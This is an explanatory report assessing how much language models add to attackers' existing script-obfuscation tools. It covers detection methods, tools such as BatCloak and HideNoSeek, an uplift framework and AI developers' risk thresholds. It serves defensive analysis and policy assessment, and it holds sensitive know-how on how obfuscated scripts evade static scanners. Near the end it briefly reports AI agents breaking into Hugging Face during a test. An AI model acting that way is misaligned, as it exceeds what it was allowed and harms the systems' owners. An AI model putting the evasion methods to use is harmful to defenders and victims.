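# How much language models add to attackers' existing tools for script obfuscation

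## What script obfuscation is and what it does for an attacker

Script obfuscation is rewriting a program's source text so that it is harder to read or recognise but the program still does the same thing. Software companies use it to protect code they have to give to customers. Attackers use it to get malicious code past security products and the people who run them. For years they have had free or cheap programs that do the rewriting automatically. Large language models that can write and rewrite code (from here on, language models) offer another way to do it. How much they add to attackers' existing tools is disputed, partly because researchers measure success in different ways.

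### Scripts and why attackers use them

A script is a program that another program, called an interpreter, runs from readable source text. Web pages contain JavaScript, and Windows machines run PowerShell, VBScript and batch files, which administrators use to automate routine jobs. Most other software reaches users as compiled machine instructions, which few people can read.

Scripts suit attackers because the interpreter is usually already on the victim's machine. According to Elastic, a security company, attackers' use of these built-in interpreters blends in with the scripts administrators and developers run every day. Scripts are also plain text, so an attacker can edit one and send out a new version within minutes.

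Scripts appear at several points in an attack. On a phishing page, which imitates a genuine web page, JavaScript may display the false login form and send off the visitor's password. *ScriptNet* (2019), a paper on a detector for malicious JavaScript, lists web pages, PDF documents and email attachments as common carriers. In an intrusion into a company's network, the script tends to run early. An employee opens an attachment, and a small script runs and fetches the payload, the part of a malicious program that does the harm. The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. Its entry on JavaScript, *Command and Scripting Interpreter* (2020), covers scripts on websites and scripts that attackers download later in an attack. According to the entry, attackers very commonly obfuscate such scripts because they are text.

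Security companies' figures suggest that running scripts is a large part of what attackers do. Hacıoğlu (2026) reports in *Procedure Examples of T1059 Command and Scripting Interpreter Across ATT&CK* that 27% of the 1.1 million malware samples in one company's collection used a script or command interpreter. Red Canary, another security company, has placed PowerShell among its four most common attack techniques every year since its first report in 2019. Both measures count the use of interpreters with or without obfuscation, and they depend on what each company collects.

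### What obfuscation changes

The methods fall into a few broad families, which attackers often combine:

- Renaming replaces meaningful names in the code, such as "password", with meaningless or misleading ones.
- Splitting or encoding strings breaks up the pieces of text inside a program, such as web addresses, or stores them in another notation, and the program puts them back together when it runs.
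- Adding dead code inserts instructions that have no effect on the result.
- Restructuring control flow changes the order and branching of the program's steps on the page, while the computer still carries them out in an order that gives the same result.

A greeting program in JavaScript shows the effect of the simpler families. In its plain form it reads:

```
const name = "Ana";
console.log("Hello, " + name);
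```

An obfuscated version might read:

```
const q7 = "An" + "a";
const k2 = 41 * 2;
console.log(["Hel", "lo, "].join("") + q7);
```

Both programs print "Hello, Ana". In the second, "name" is replaced with a meaningless name, two strings are split into pieces, and there is a multiplication whose result is never used. A programmer would understand it in seconds. Real obfuscated scripts run to hundreds or thousands of lines, with several layers of encoding.

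Obfuscation is different from minification, in which developers strip out spaces and shorten names so that pages load faster. Minified code is also hard to read, though less so, and it is far more common. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) summarises an earlier study of scripts on the 100,000 most popular websites, which found that 38% were minified and fewer than 1% obfuscated. A heavily obfuscated script is therefore unusual and may draw attention. But Curtsinger and colleagues, whose measurements *ScriptNet* cites, found that obfuscation looks much the same in malicious and harmless files, and concluded that a detector cannot rely on its presence alone.

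### Three obstacles: static detection, analysts and behavioural detection

Whether obfuscation "works" depends on what the attacker needs to get past.

Static detection means judging a file by its text or structure without running it. The simplest scanners search for strings that appear in known malware. More elaborate products use a classifier, a statistical model trained on many malicious and harmless scripts. Obfuscation changes the text and structure that both methods rely on. A rule that searches for the word "Hello" would match the plain greeting program above but miss the obfuscated one.

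Obfuscation mostly delays human analysts. *CASCADE* (2025), a paper on a Google system for deobfuscation (recovering readable code from obfuscated code), lists manual reviewers among those hindered by obfuscation, along with static analysers, security filters and machine-learning detectors. But an analyst who cannot read a script at first can run it in isolation, apply deobfuscation tools or keep working at it. The delay can still be enough for the attacker if the campaign ends before the analyst finishes.

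Obfuscation alone helps an attacker much less against behavioural detection, which judges a program by what it does when it runs, because obfuscation by definition leaves that behaviour unchanged. The two greeting programs, for example, cannot be told apart by their output. A variant (a rewritten copy of a malicious script that behaves as the original does) still has to fetch the same payload and make the same changes to the machine. MITRE's entry on JavaScript advises defenders to look for a script that starts from an unusual place, such as an Office document, and then contacts the network or modifies the system. Renaming variables does not change any of these actions. Encoded text must also be decoded before the interpreter can run it, so MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2017) recommends products that examine commands after decoding.

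A script may pass every static scanner and still set off an alarm as soon as it runs. To avoid the alarm, an attacker must change what the script does or when, which is a different task from disguising its text.

This argument has limits. Some defences never run the file. A simple mail filter, for example, may check only an attachment's text, so static detection is the only barrier at that point. Phishing pages are also harder to identify by their behaviour, because genuine login pages also show a form and send what the visitor types to a server.

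A 2025 campaign shows how much the three obstacles can differ. VirusTotal's *Uncovering a Colombian Malware Campaign with AI Code Analysis* (2025) describes 44 files from a single operation, which the attackers had sent by email. The files were SVGs, a text-based image format that can contain JavaScript. The attackers had obfuscated the code, varied it slightly from file to file and padded it with large amounts of dead code. Static detection failed completely, as VirusTotal, a public service that scans submitted files with many vendors' detection engines, found that none of the engines had flagged the files. Yet when VirusTotal's staff opened one in a controlled environment, it openly displayed a fake Colombian court portal and delivered a malicious archive. The analysts also noticed that the attackers had left the same Spanish comments in many of the files, and a basic search rule for those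 comments returned 523 matches from the previous year.

Code Insight, a VirusTotal feature that uses a language model to summarise code, found the files. VirusTotal was announcing that it had just extended the feature to SVG files, so it probably chose a flattering example. The basic facts do not depend on the feature, but they also do not show that a behavioural product would have stopped the files on a victim's machine, which VirusTotal did not test.

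### How to read a VirusTotal count

Much of the evidence on obfuscation comes as VirusTotal counts, such as "3 of 63", which means that three of the 63 engines that scanned the file flagged it. It is easy to read too much or too little into a low count.

The "3 of 63" is a real result for an old Flash file that turned out to be a game. VirusTotal explains that the game's developers had obfuscated parts of the code and used encryption, as games often do to prevent tampering, and that this probably made the file look suspicious. The 44 files in the Colombian campaign were malicious but had a count of zero.

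A file that no engine on VirusTotal detects could still be blocked on a defended network. In *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?*, VirusTotal warns against using its service to compare antivirus products. It runs command-line versions of the engines, while the same vendors' desktop products may add behavioural analysis and a firewall. Some vendors also choose different settings for VirusTotal than their customers have.

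For scripts, VirusTotal's results can differ widely from those of a full antivirus product, and this has been true since at least 2008. Stevens (2008), a security researcher who had put questions to VirusTotal's staff, gave the example of a McAfee product for companies that intercepted each VBScript or JavaScript file just before Windows ran it. The command-line version on VirusTotal could not do this, so a heavily obfuscated script could pass there and still be caught on a machine with the full product.

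Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) gives two more reasons for caution. Mail and web filters consider context, such as the reputation of the sender or website, and in most cases they block the malware because of it. The file that people upload is also often only a wrapper. Vawtrak, a program that stole banking details, had its payload inside three successive layers, which its makers could easily change. The final test of a product is whether it blocks the payload or prevents it from acting.

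But according to the same article, filter makers typically build the command-line versions into their mail and web products, so if a scanner misses a file on VirusTotal, that component of a real filter may well miss it too. A low count is therefore fair evidence about static detection but weak evidence about anything beyond it.

Studies of rewriting usually report how many fewer engines flagged the variant than the original. Some detections rely on an exact fingerprint of a known file, so any edit, even one extra space, defeats them. Part of the drop may therefore have nothing to do with the quality of the rewriting. To measure the language model's contribution, researchers also need to count how many engines flag the same script after an ordinary obfuscator has processed it.

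### What a language model does differently

Here, an obfuscator is a conventional program that obfuscates code by fixed rules, without a language model. Given the greeting program, it might replace every name according to a pattern and encode every string in the same way. It can do this quickly and repeatedly, but the rules leave traces, which is a drawback for the attacker. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, by Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, makes this its central contrast, explaining that defenders know the popular obfuscators and can recognise their output because the changes follow a predefined form.

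A language model can rewrite a script by giving a variable a different but plausible name, adding a comment, or carrying out the same step with other instructions, and the result may look like something a programmer wrote. Unit 42 found such rewrites much more natural-looking than an obfuscator's output, and so harder to detect. If that holds generally, a model can give an attacker a disguised script that does not look disguised, which most obfuscators are not designed to produce. How well particular obfuscators evade current scanners is a separate question. The contrast between models and obfuscators is also less sharp than this suggests, because an attacker can have a model write a fixed-rule obfuscator.

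Because a language model writes new text, the rewritten script may not do what the original did. Unit 42 had to check each rewrite with a separate tool and discard those whose behaviour had changed. *On Obfuscating JavaScript Code Using Large Language Models*, a student thesis, had mixed results even with simple, harmless programs. Some rewrites differed greatly from the original and still worked, while others behaved differently, contained errors or had hardly changed. The problem is at least as serious when a model writes the whole script. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) points out that a generated script can closely resemble real malware in structure and still fail because of one small mistake. The researchers therefore ran the generated scripts and the real ones in separate virtual machines and compared what they did.

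Obfuscators can also change a script's behavior by mistake. *OBsmith* (2025), a paper on testing JavaScript obfuscators, argues for automated checks that the output still behaves as the input did. But a fault in a fixed rule tends to recur under the same conditions, so a developer can find and repair it once, whereas a language model may make a different mistake each time.

A broken script can easily evade detection, since it may do nothing that a behavioural product could flag. Unless the researchers ran their variants to check that they still worked, a high evasion rate may include broken scripts.

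Language models can obfuscate scripts, but attackers can also do this without them. ThreatDown, a security company, describes a way of disguising JavaScript that was published in October 2024 and appeared in malicious code within months. The company writes that attackers can use it without AI, though AI might make it easier. The Colombian files reached a detection count of zero, and VirusTotal does not attribute them to a language model or to any particular tool. The baseline is what the same attacker could achieve with existing tools, services and skill, without a language model. The evidence has to show how much a model adds to that, for which attackers, and against which of the defences described above.

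## The record of existing obfuscation tools

Attackers can already choose among free obfuscators, commercial code protectors and malware kits with a built-in obfuscator. The results they get with these tools are the baseline for judging what language models add. Researchers have measured how often scanners recognise the output of several of these tools.

### Free obfuscators

Obfuscator.io is a popular tool for obfuscating JavaScript. Users can paste code into its website or install it as a package from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. Unit 42 put the package at more than 180,000 downloads a week in 2024 and reported that attackers often use it to obfuscate code in bulk. The download figure includes software companies and automated systems that fetch the package each time they rebuild a program, so it shows that the tool is easy to get but is weak evidence of how many attackers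 use it.

Downloads are also a poor guide to which tools turn up on websites. *Anything to Hide?* (Skolka, Staicu and Pradel, 2019), the survey of the 100,000 most popular websites that *Nowhere to Hide* summarises, found 2,842 obfuscated scripts among 424,023 different ones. Most of the obfuscated code resembled the output of the DaftLogic Obfuscator, a free online tool. Only 71 scripts resembled the output of javascript-obfuscator, despite its popularity on npm. The researchers suggest that developers may use the npm tools more for JavaScript that runs outside the browser.

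Users of these tools only have to supply a script and choose some options, but the tools sometimes break the code. Skolka and colleagues ran ten widely used JavaScript libraries through 46 configurations of twelve minifiers and obfuscators, then checked the results with the libraries' own tests. Only about half of the transformed code kept its original behaviour completely. This was a strict standard, since one library alone had 7,492 tests, and a short malicious script probably has fewer places to break. Still, when a language model breaks some of the scripts it rewrites, its error rate should be compared with that of these tools.

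The best-documented free tool for obfuscating PowerShell is Invoke-Obfuscation, by the security researcher Daniel Bohannon. In 2017 he and Lee Holmes of Microsoft presented a detector for obfuscated PowerShell at the hacker conference DEF CON. DEF CON's *Revoke-Obfuscation* (2017), the programme entry for their talk, states that antivirus rules that search the text of a command work "sometimes", and that detection through AMSI, a Windows interface that lets an antivirus product examine script code as it is about to run, does significantly better. It adds that techniques like those in Invoke-Obfuscation "can and do bypass both approaches".

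The second result matters more because, even though AMSI can pass the product a decoded script, an attacker may have disguised the decoded code as well. But the entry gives no success rate, and it introduces a detector meant to solve the problem it describes.

### Traces that give a tool away

*Revoke-Obfuscation*, by Bohannon and Holmes, describes a detector that uses statistical analysis to judge whether someone has obfuscated a script. The detector relies on the traces left by obfuscation tools' fixed rules, so it does not need to find a known malicious string.

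Some of these traces are obvious. The obfuscator jfogs, for example, gives many variables a name made of "$fog$" and a number. Other traces are spread through the structure of the code, and classifiers can learn to detect them. Skolka and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of five obfuscators and tested it on scripts outside its training data. Each classifier distinguished its own tool's output from other code with at least 99.68% accuracy. The classifiers could even tell apart two tools that share many techniques.

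The researchers had the tools and could produce as many training examples as they liked. Defenders can do the same with any obfuscator that is free to download, but they are worse off with a tool its owner keeps private. Roughly 150 of the 2,842 obfuscated scripts in the website survey matched none of the five tools.

An attacker who switches to an unfamiliar obfuscator can still be detected, because different tools use similar methods. In *Statically Detecting JavaScript Obfuscation and Minification Techniques in the Wild*, Moog, Demmel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise minified or obfuscated code. They then tested it on 10,000 scripts obfuscated with the DaftLogic Obfuscator, a tool they had left out of the training, and it recognised 99.52% of them as transformed.

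Defenders can also try to undo the obfuscation. Li, Chen and colleagues describe static detection of PowerShell attacks as "inherently vulnerable to obfuscations", because a script can assemble pieces of itself in many ways. Their program finds the obfuscated pieces and runs them in an emulator to recover the readable code. A scanner can then examine that code, so the attacker's choice of tool matters less.

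### How common obfuscation is in ordinary code

How strongly obfuscation suggests that a script is malicious depends on how common it is in harmless code and in malware. In the table, "transformed" means minified, obfuscated or both.

| Scripts examined | Source | Transformed | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 most popular websites | Skolka and colleagues | 38.5% | 0.67% |
| 10,000 most popular websites, 2020 | Moog and colleagues | 68.6% | 0.40% |
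| 10,000 most downloaded npm packages, 2020 | Moog and colleagues | 8.7% | 0.25% |
| Three malware collections, 2015–2017 | Moog and colleagues | 29%, 66% and 73% | – |

The two website surveys differ partly because Moog and colleagues looked at more popular sites, which minify more of their code. Their survey also included files of up to 2 megabytes, while the earlier survey's 40-kilobyte limit excluded many minified libraries.

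The measured rates of obfuscation in malware are lower than one might expect, and the true rates are probably higher. The researchers read 100 malicious scripts that their classifier had labeled as ordinary code and found that 57 were obfuscated, but only by renaming variables. Another 25 were plain code, and the remaining 18 were hard to label. Attackers may also put a small obfuscated part inside a much larger harmless file, which the classifier then labels as ordinary.

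Renaming alone can be useful to an attacker. Moog and colleagues describe campaigns that sent each victim a script with the same structure but different names, so that every file had its own fingerprint. The scripts date from 2015 to 2017, so attackers could produce a unique file for every victim long before language models could write usable code. A model that also does this adds little unless its variants differ in ways that affect whether a scanner detects them.

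Or Katz, a researcher at the internet company Akamai, later analysed more than 30,000 harmless and malicious scripts. Dark Reading's *JavaScript Packing Found in More Than 25% of Malicious Sites* (2021) reports that his method recognises the templates of common packers, which are obfuscators that compress or encode a whole script. ITPro's *A quarter of all malicious JavaScript is obfuscated* reports that 0.5% of the 20,000 top-ranking websites also used obfuscation. Some were hiding how their code worked, some were protecting email addresses, and some had taken obfuscated code from another company. Katz's method probably misses scripts from private tools because it looks for common templates.

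Suppose one script in 1,000 is malicious, a quarter of malicious scripts are obfuscated, and 0.5% of harmless ones are. A million scripts would then include 250 that are malicious and obfuscated and 4,995 that are harmless and obfuscated. If a scanner blocked every obfuscated script, about 95% of the scripts it blocked would be harmless, and it would still miss 750 malicious ones. The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption. The malicious share would be far higher among scripts attached to emails from strangers, and a mail filter could reasonably block all such scripts.

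An attacker therefore gains most from natural-looking code where an obfuscated script would stand out. On the web, a scanner can still use the type of obfuscation as a clue to whether a script is malicious. Moog and colleagues found that legitimate developers mostly use simple minification, while malicious scripts more often have disguised names and strings.

### BatCloak: a conventional tool that scanners missed

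BatCloak, an engine that obfuscates Windows batch files, is a clear counterexample to the claim that scanners can easily spot conventional obfuscation. Trend Micro's *Analyzing the FUD Malware Obfuscation Engine BatCloak* (2023) reports on 784 batch files that the company's researchers collected from a public repository between September 2022 and June 2023. For 80% of the files, no security product in the repository had raised an alarm, and the average was less than one detection per file. "FUD" stands for "fully undetectable", a term that sellers of such tools like to use.

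The Hacker News' *Malware Fully Undetectable* (2023) gives a more exact share, 79.6%, or about 624 files. It also reports that BatCloak was the core of Jlaive, an off-the-shelf program for building malicious batch files. An attacker therefore did not have to write any obfuscation code to get this result.

BatCloak's output did have recognisable traces. Trend Micro's *SeroXen Incorporates Latest BatCloak Engine Iteration* describes regular patterns in files from a later version. The files were typically 10 to 15 megabytes, which is unusually large for a batch file. Trend Micro's researchers published a detection rule for them and a script that recovers the hidden commands. An analyst who studied the files could see the obfuscator's rules, but most scanners did not yet check for them. Unit 42's view that defenders reliably detect off-the-shelf tools fits JavaScript obfuscators that defenders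 have known for years, but it does not hold for every conventional tool at all times.

The 80% figure is for static detection and has all the limits of scan counts from a public service. It also reflects more than obfuscation, because the builder encrypted the payload and, according to The Hacker News, had features for bypassing AMSI. Without a count for the same malware undisguised, nobody can say how many detections the obfuscation alone removed.

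Weaker evidence suggests that the files also got past full antivirus products. Trend Micro's *SeroXen Mechanisms* describes forum posts by victims of SeroXen, a remote access trojan (a program that gives an attacker control of someone else's computer) that includes BatCloak. Many had noticed suspicious activity, installed antivirus software on other users' advice and found that it detected nothing. The posts show that such failures happened but not how often, because people whose antivirus had blocked the file at the start had no reason to post.

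Defenders' detection rules go out of date quickly when toolmakers keep releasing new versions. Trend Micro lists Jlaive, BatCrypt, CryBat, Exe2Bat and ScrubCrypt as batch obfuscators by one author, who also received credit for helping with SeroXen. The obfuscation gained more layers over time. Attackers were disguising batch files before any of these tools appeared, and SC Media gives the TrickBot group as an example. The author's tools supplied new disguises that other people could use without understanding them, while the author did the work of keeping ahead of the scanners.

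### Prices and skill

*SeroXen RAT*, an entry in an online threat database, cites AT&T for SeroXen's price of $15 a month or $60 for a lifetime licence. This covered the whole trojan, including its obfuscation. Trend Micro found a free cracked version on a hacking forum and described the cost of entry as "low to null".

Buyers needed no contacts in the criminal world to get the trojan. It had an ordinary-looking website with a support team that answered on weekdays, and resellers promoted it on YouTube and TikTok. One video presented as a review also served as a tutorial. Some would-be customers wanted to take over accounts on the children's gaming platform Roblox. Trend Micro concluded that the tool was within reach of "script kiddies", inexperienced attackers who rely on programs written by others.

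The sellers advertised a guarantee that SeroXen would get past Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, both when it scanned the file and when the file ran. The BatCloak scan counts support only the claim about scanning. Supply was also unreliable. A shutdown notice appeared on the website around the end of May 2023. Trend Micro suspected the notice was for show, but a distributor later confirmed that sales had stopped.

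Other sellers offer services that alter a customer's malware file to try to get it past scanners. The SeroXen price is not a good guide to what these services charge, because it was for a finished product from 2023 that the seller could copy at no cost. A service has to check each file against current scanners and alter it again when they start to detect it.

Criminals also use commercial products made for legitimate customers. Candid.Technology's *Pyarmor Pro upgrade boosts Batloader malware's stealth capability* reports Trend Micro's finding that Water Minyades, the group behind the Batloader malware, had begun to protect its Python scripts with Pyarmor Pro, an advanced version of a tool that developers use to protect their own code. Security companies cannot treat every script protected with such a product as malware, because that would harm its legitimate users.

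In 2023, an inexperienced attacker could get a ready-made kit for $60 or less whose output often triggered no scanner. In those cases, a language model could hardly do better against static detection. It could still help if the kit became unavailable, if scanners had learned to detect its output, or if the target used behavioural detection that the kit could not evade. A skilled attacker has less need of a kit and might use a model mainly to save time writing and updating a private obfuscator.

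### Natural-looking code without a language model

BatCloak's files were hard to detect, but they clearly didn't look like ordinary code. Years before language models were good at programming, researchers could also make malicious scripts resemble harmless ones, at least in structure. In *HideNoSeek*, Fass, Backes and Stock (2019) observed that malicious obfuscation leaves traces in a script's syntax that detectors use, and they set out to produce malicious JavaScript without those traces.

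HideNoSeek disguises a malicious script by giving it exactly the same syntax tree as a harmless one. A syntax tree is an outline of a script's grammar. It shows, for example, that one statement sets a variable and the next calls a function, but omits the names and values involved. HideNoSeek finds parts of the two scripts' trees that have the same shape, replaces those parts of the harmless script with their malicious counterparts, and adjusts the rest so that the code can still run. A detector that relies only on the tree cannot distinguish the result from the harmless script, and the attacker needs no access to the detector.

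HideNoSeek generated 91,020 variants from 23 malicious scripts, each with the structure of code from one of the 10,000 most popular websites. A classifier trained in the usual way missed 99.98% of them. After retraining on HideNoSeek's output, the classifier wrongly flagged more than 88% of harmless scripts. The researchers also submitted 88 variants to VirusTotal, where 48 to 60 engines scanned each one. Only eight variants were flagged, each by one or two engines.

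Of the 1,631 variants that the program built from versions of jQuery, a common JavaScript library, 1,175 (72%) ran without an error. The 88 files sent to VirusTotal were among those that ran, but the researchers could confirm malicious behaviour in only 59 of them, sometimes after calling the malicious part by hand or changing a condition in the code. A low detection count for the other 29 may have been of no use to an attacker.

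The method also suits some attacks much better than others. The variants were large because they took their structure from whole web pages or libraries. To use one, an attacker would have to break into a website and replace its code, or persuade developers to install a doctored library. One of the 23 scripts did not fit into any website. Another, which downloads further malware, fitted into only ten, even after the researchers had rewritten part of it by hand.

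HideNoSeek weakens the argument that natural-looking disguise is new with language models. The syntax tree of its output exactly matches that of harmless code, which is a closer structural match than a model is likely to produce. But this resemblance is meant for machines, and the program does not try to choose sensible variable names or write comments that would reassure a human reader, as a language model can. Three specialists developed the method, and their experiments do not show that any attacker has used it. If a language model lets someone without that training produce code that looks harmless to both scanners and people, that person would gain more than the novelty of the technique suggests.

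## How uplift is defined and the standards assessors apply

Marginal uplift is the gain a language model gives an attacker over existing tools. Measuring it means comparing the same attacker with and without a model, with the same skill, budget and target, and with every existing tool available in both cases. If researchers compared a beginner who has a model with a beginner who has no tools, they would credit the model with results that a free obfuscator also gives.

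An attacker who starts using a model still has the obfuscator, so the comparison is:

uplift = best result with existing tools and a model − best result with existing tools alone

If a model's rewrites get past a scanner less often than an obfuscator's, an attacker who knows this will keep using the obfuscator, so the uplift in evasion is zero, not negative. If combining the two works best, comparing the model with the obfuscator understates the uplift.

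### Five kinds of gain

"Best result" can mean at least five things:

- **Evasion rate:** the share of scripts that get past a particular defence.
- **Time:** how long it takes to produce a working disguised script, or to replace one that scanners have learned to detect.
- **Money:** what the attacker pays for tools, services and other people's work.
- **Skill:** how much the attacker has to know.
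- **Number of distinct variants:** how many copies differ enough that a rule for detecting one does not detect the rest.

The baseline differs for each measure of uplift. SeroXen cost at most $60 in 2023, so a model could have saved an inexperienced buyer very little money. HideNoSeek's variants got past one kind of classifier almost every time, so a model could barely improve the evasion rate against that classifier. But if a model let a beginner get the same result, the only gain would be that the attack required less skill, and a study that measured only evasion would miss it.

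Variants are best counted by how many separate detection rules a defender would need to catch them all. The number of different files is a poor measure because renaming alone can give every copy its own fingerprint.

A model may save an attacker the work of learning an obfuscator but take more time than it saves, because some of the rewritten scripts no longer work and someone has to find out which. Whether the model is still worth using depends on the attacker's skill, since a skilled programmer can quickly find and repair a broken script that a beginner may not notice is broken.

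### The marginal-risk framework

The best-known general method for such comparisons comes from the debate over whether developers should let anyone download their models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a framework for judging the marginal risk of open foundation models, which are large general-purpose models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are widely available. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists its six steps. Applied to script obfuscation, they would run roughly as follows:

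1. Specify the threat. "Criminals will use AI to hide malware" is too vague. "A beginner will disguise a malicious email attachment well enough to pass a company's mail filter" can be tested.
2. Analyse the risk that already exists without the models. This is the record of obfuscators, kits and services.
3. Analyse the defences that already exist, such as static scanners, behavioural detection and human analysts.
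4. Present evidence of the marginal risk, meaning how much more the attacker achieves with a model.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against the additional risk. A new detection rule may be enough, or defenders may have to replace a whole class of scanner.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models over pre-existing technologies for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks. That conclusion is more than two years old and models have improved greatly since, but their explanation of why researchers disagree is less dated. They found that earlier studies had covered different parts of the framework and made different assumptions. The literature on obfuscation has the same problem. A study that counts how many VirusTotal engines miss a rewritten script offers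 evidence for the fourth step, but may have no figure for the second and omit the fifth. Another study may show that defenders can retrain a classifier to catch the rewritten scripts, and the two can appear to contradict each other even if both are right.

The framework also permits two baselines. In a related policy brief, which the Columbia proceedings summarise, Bommasani, Kapoor and others recommend judging open models relative to either closed models or pre-existing technologies. The two baselines can give opposite answers. If a closed model already disguises scripts well, an open model of equal ability adds little to what closed models offer, however much it adds to pre-existing technologies. The baseline of pre-existing technologies is the relevant one for measuring what language models add to attackers' existing tools.

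### A worked example

In an invented example, an attacker makes 100 disguised scripts with an obfuscator and another 100 with a language model. All of the obfuscator's scripts run, and 30 pass a static scan. Only 80 of the model's scripts run, but 48 of those pass the scan. Behavioural detection then stops 95% of the scripts that reach it, regardless of which tool made them.

| | Obfuscator | Language model | Difference | Relative gain |
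|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts made | 100 | 100 | 0 | – |
| Scripts that run | 100 | 80 | −20 | – |
| Run and pass the static scan | 30 | 48 | 18 | 60% |
| Also get past behavioural detection | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 60% |

The second defence, behavioural detection, cuts the model's advantage from 18 scripts to less than one. The relative gain remains 60% because the defence removes the same share of scripts from both groups.

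A company deciding how worried to be needs to know the difference. For a company with both defences, the attacker's switch to a model adds an average of 0.9 successful attacks per 100 such scripts, which is a small problem. The same switch adds 18 if the company has only the static scanner, which is serious.

The relative gain matters to anyone concerned with attacks in general. If an attacker sent a million scripts to well-defended machines, 15,000 would get through with the obfuscator and 24,000 with the model. A figure of "0.9 per hundred" makes those 9,000 additional successes easy to miss. A headline such as "AI makes malware 60% more evasive" would be true at both stages but would leave out that the second defence stops nearly everything.

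The result depends heavily on the assumption that behavioural detection stops the model's and the obfuscator's scripts at the same rate. If it stopped 97% of the model's scripts and 95% of the obfuscator's, 1.44 of the model's scripts would get through, compared with 1.5 of the obfuscator's. That difference of two percentage points would cancel the model's large advantage against static detection. A study that measures only static detection cannot rule out a difference in either direction.

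The result also depends on which denominator researchers choose. Among scripts that run, the model's pass rate is 60%, twice the baseline of 30%. Among all scripts generated, it is 48% against 30%. The first comparison fits an attacker who can easily discard broken scripts, and the second fits one who cannot tell which are broken.

An attacker who wants 100 scripts that pass the scan would need about 333 from the obfuscator or 208 from the model. The obfuscator can make the extra 125 almost instantly and for free. If the attacker can check in advance which scripts pass, the model's higher evasion rate may therefore be worth very little, unless its scripts also stay undetected for longer.

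### Developers' thresholds for severe harm

The companies that develop the most capable language models publish rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. They wrote these rules for disasters, so whether better obfuscation could trigger them depends largely on whether it could help cause one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks a type of capability most closely if the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

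The "net new" criterion is close to marginal uplift. An outcome is net new if nobody could achieve it using existing tools and resources without advanced AI. OpenAI specifies that this includes achieving it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A model could therefore meet the criterion by enabling less skilled people to carry out an old kind of attack, or by making the attack much cheaper.

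OpenAI gives tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline. A fixed date keeps the baseline from rising with each new model. But for obfuscation, a strict 2021 cutoff would leave out BatCloak, a conventional tool that attackers had, because the BatCloak files that scanners missed date from 2022 and 2023. Tools from 2021 would also probably do worse against current scanners than they did when new, which would make a model look better by comparison.

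Conventional tools already let inexperienced people disguise scripts cheaply and in bulk, so much of what a model can do for script obfuscation is not net new in scale, actor or cost. The most likely exception is that a model could help someone without training produce natural-looking code. But OpenAI applies the "net new" criterion to outcomes that involve severe harm, and uses it to choose broad areas to track, such as cybersecurity, rather than to assess individual skills within an area.

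OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker into a system). The definition introduces these examples with the word "including", so other ways may also count. If detection were the main obstacle to scaling up attacks, a model that reliably defeated it might qualify. A model that only improved the disguise of a script would not, because the attacker would still need a way in, a payload and a plan for what to do next.

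The next level up, "Critical", requires a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given a general instruction.

OpenAI has announced a revision of the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting it in August, after agents running on its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI was still using the levels in November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that the company rated the model Critical, one level above its predecessor. The Insider's Russian-language report, *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6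 Cyber*, describes that level in a way that matches the 2025 definition.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has no cybersecurity threshold in its main safety document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, lists four:

- help with known chemical or biological weapons
- help with new ones
- AI systems that could sabotage important work
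- the automation of research, with AI research as the current focus

Better obfuscation alone could not cross any of these thresholds. The policy covers catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's examples are threats to human existence and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The company leaves other concerns to its usage policy.

Anthropic restricts cyber misuse even without a threshold. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a programme with three levels of access for security professionals. The first level covers malware analysis, and only the higher levels permit simulated attacks. These controls apply to individual users and requests, so Anthropic can use them without first showing that a capability could cause a catastrophe.

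Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers severe risks, and its main thresholds are called critical capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it had narrowed their definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. A gain in obfuscation alone is very unlikely to qualify. In April 2026, Google added a lower threshold in some areas, called the tracked capability level. A modest gain in an attacker's abilities would be more likely to reach this level, if Google's assessors chose to test for it. The independent commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

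### Marginal compared with what?

Two of these documents also use "marginal", but for a different comparison. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the risk that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Under its section on marginal risk, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also disclose the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

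That comparison makes sense for a company deciding whether to release one more model, but it doesn't measure what language models as a group add to conventional tools. If ten models disguised scripts equally well, and much better than any obfuscator, each would add almost nothing to the other nine. Ten developers could then each correctly report a small marginal risk, even though attackers had gained a great deal from the models together. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is limited.

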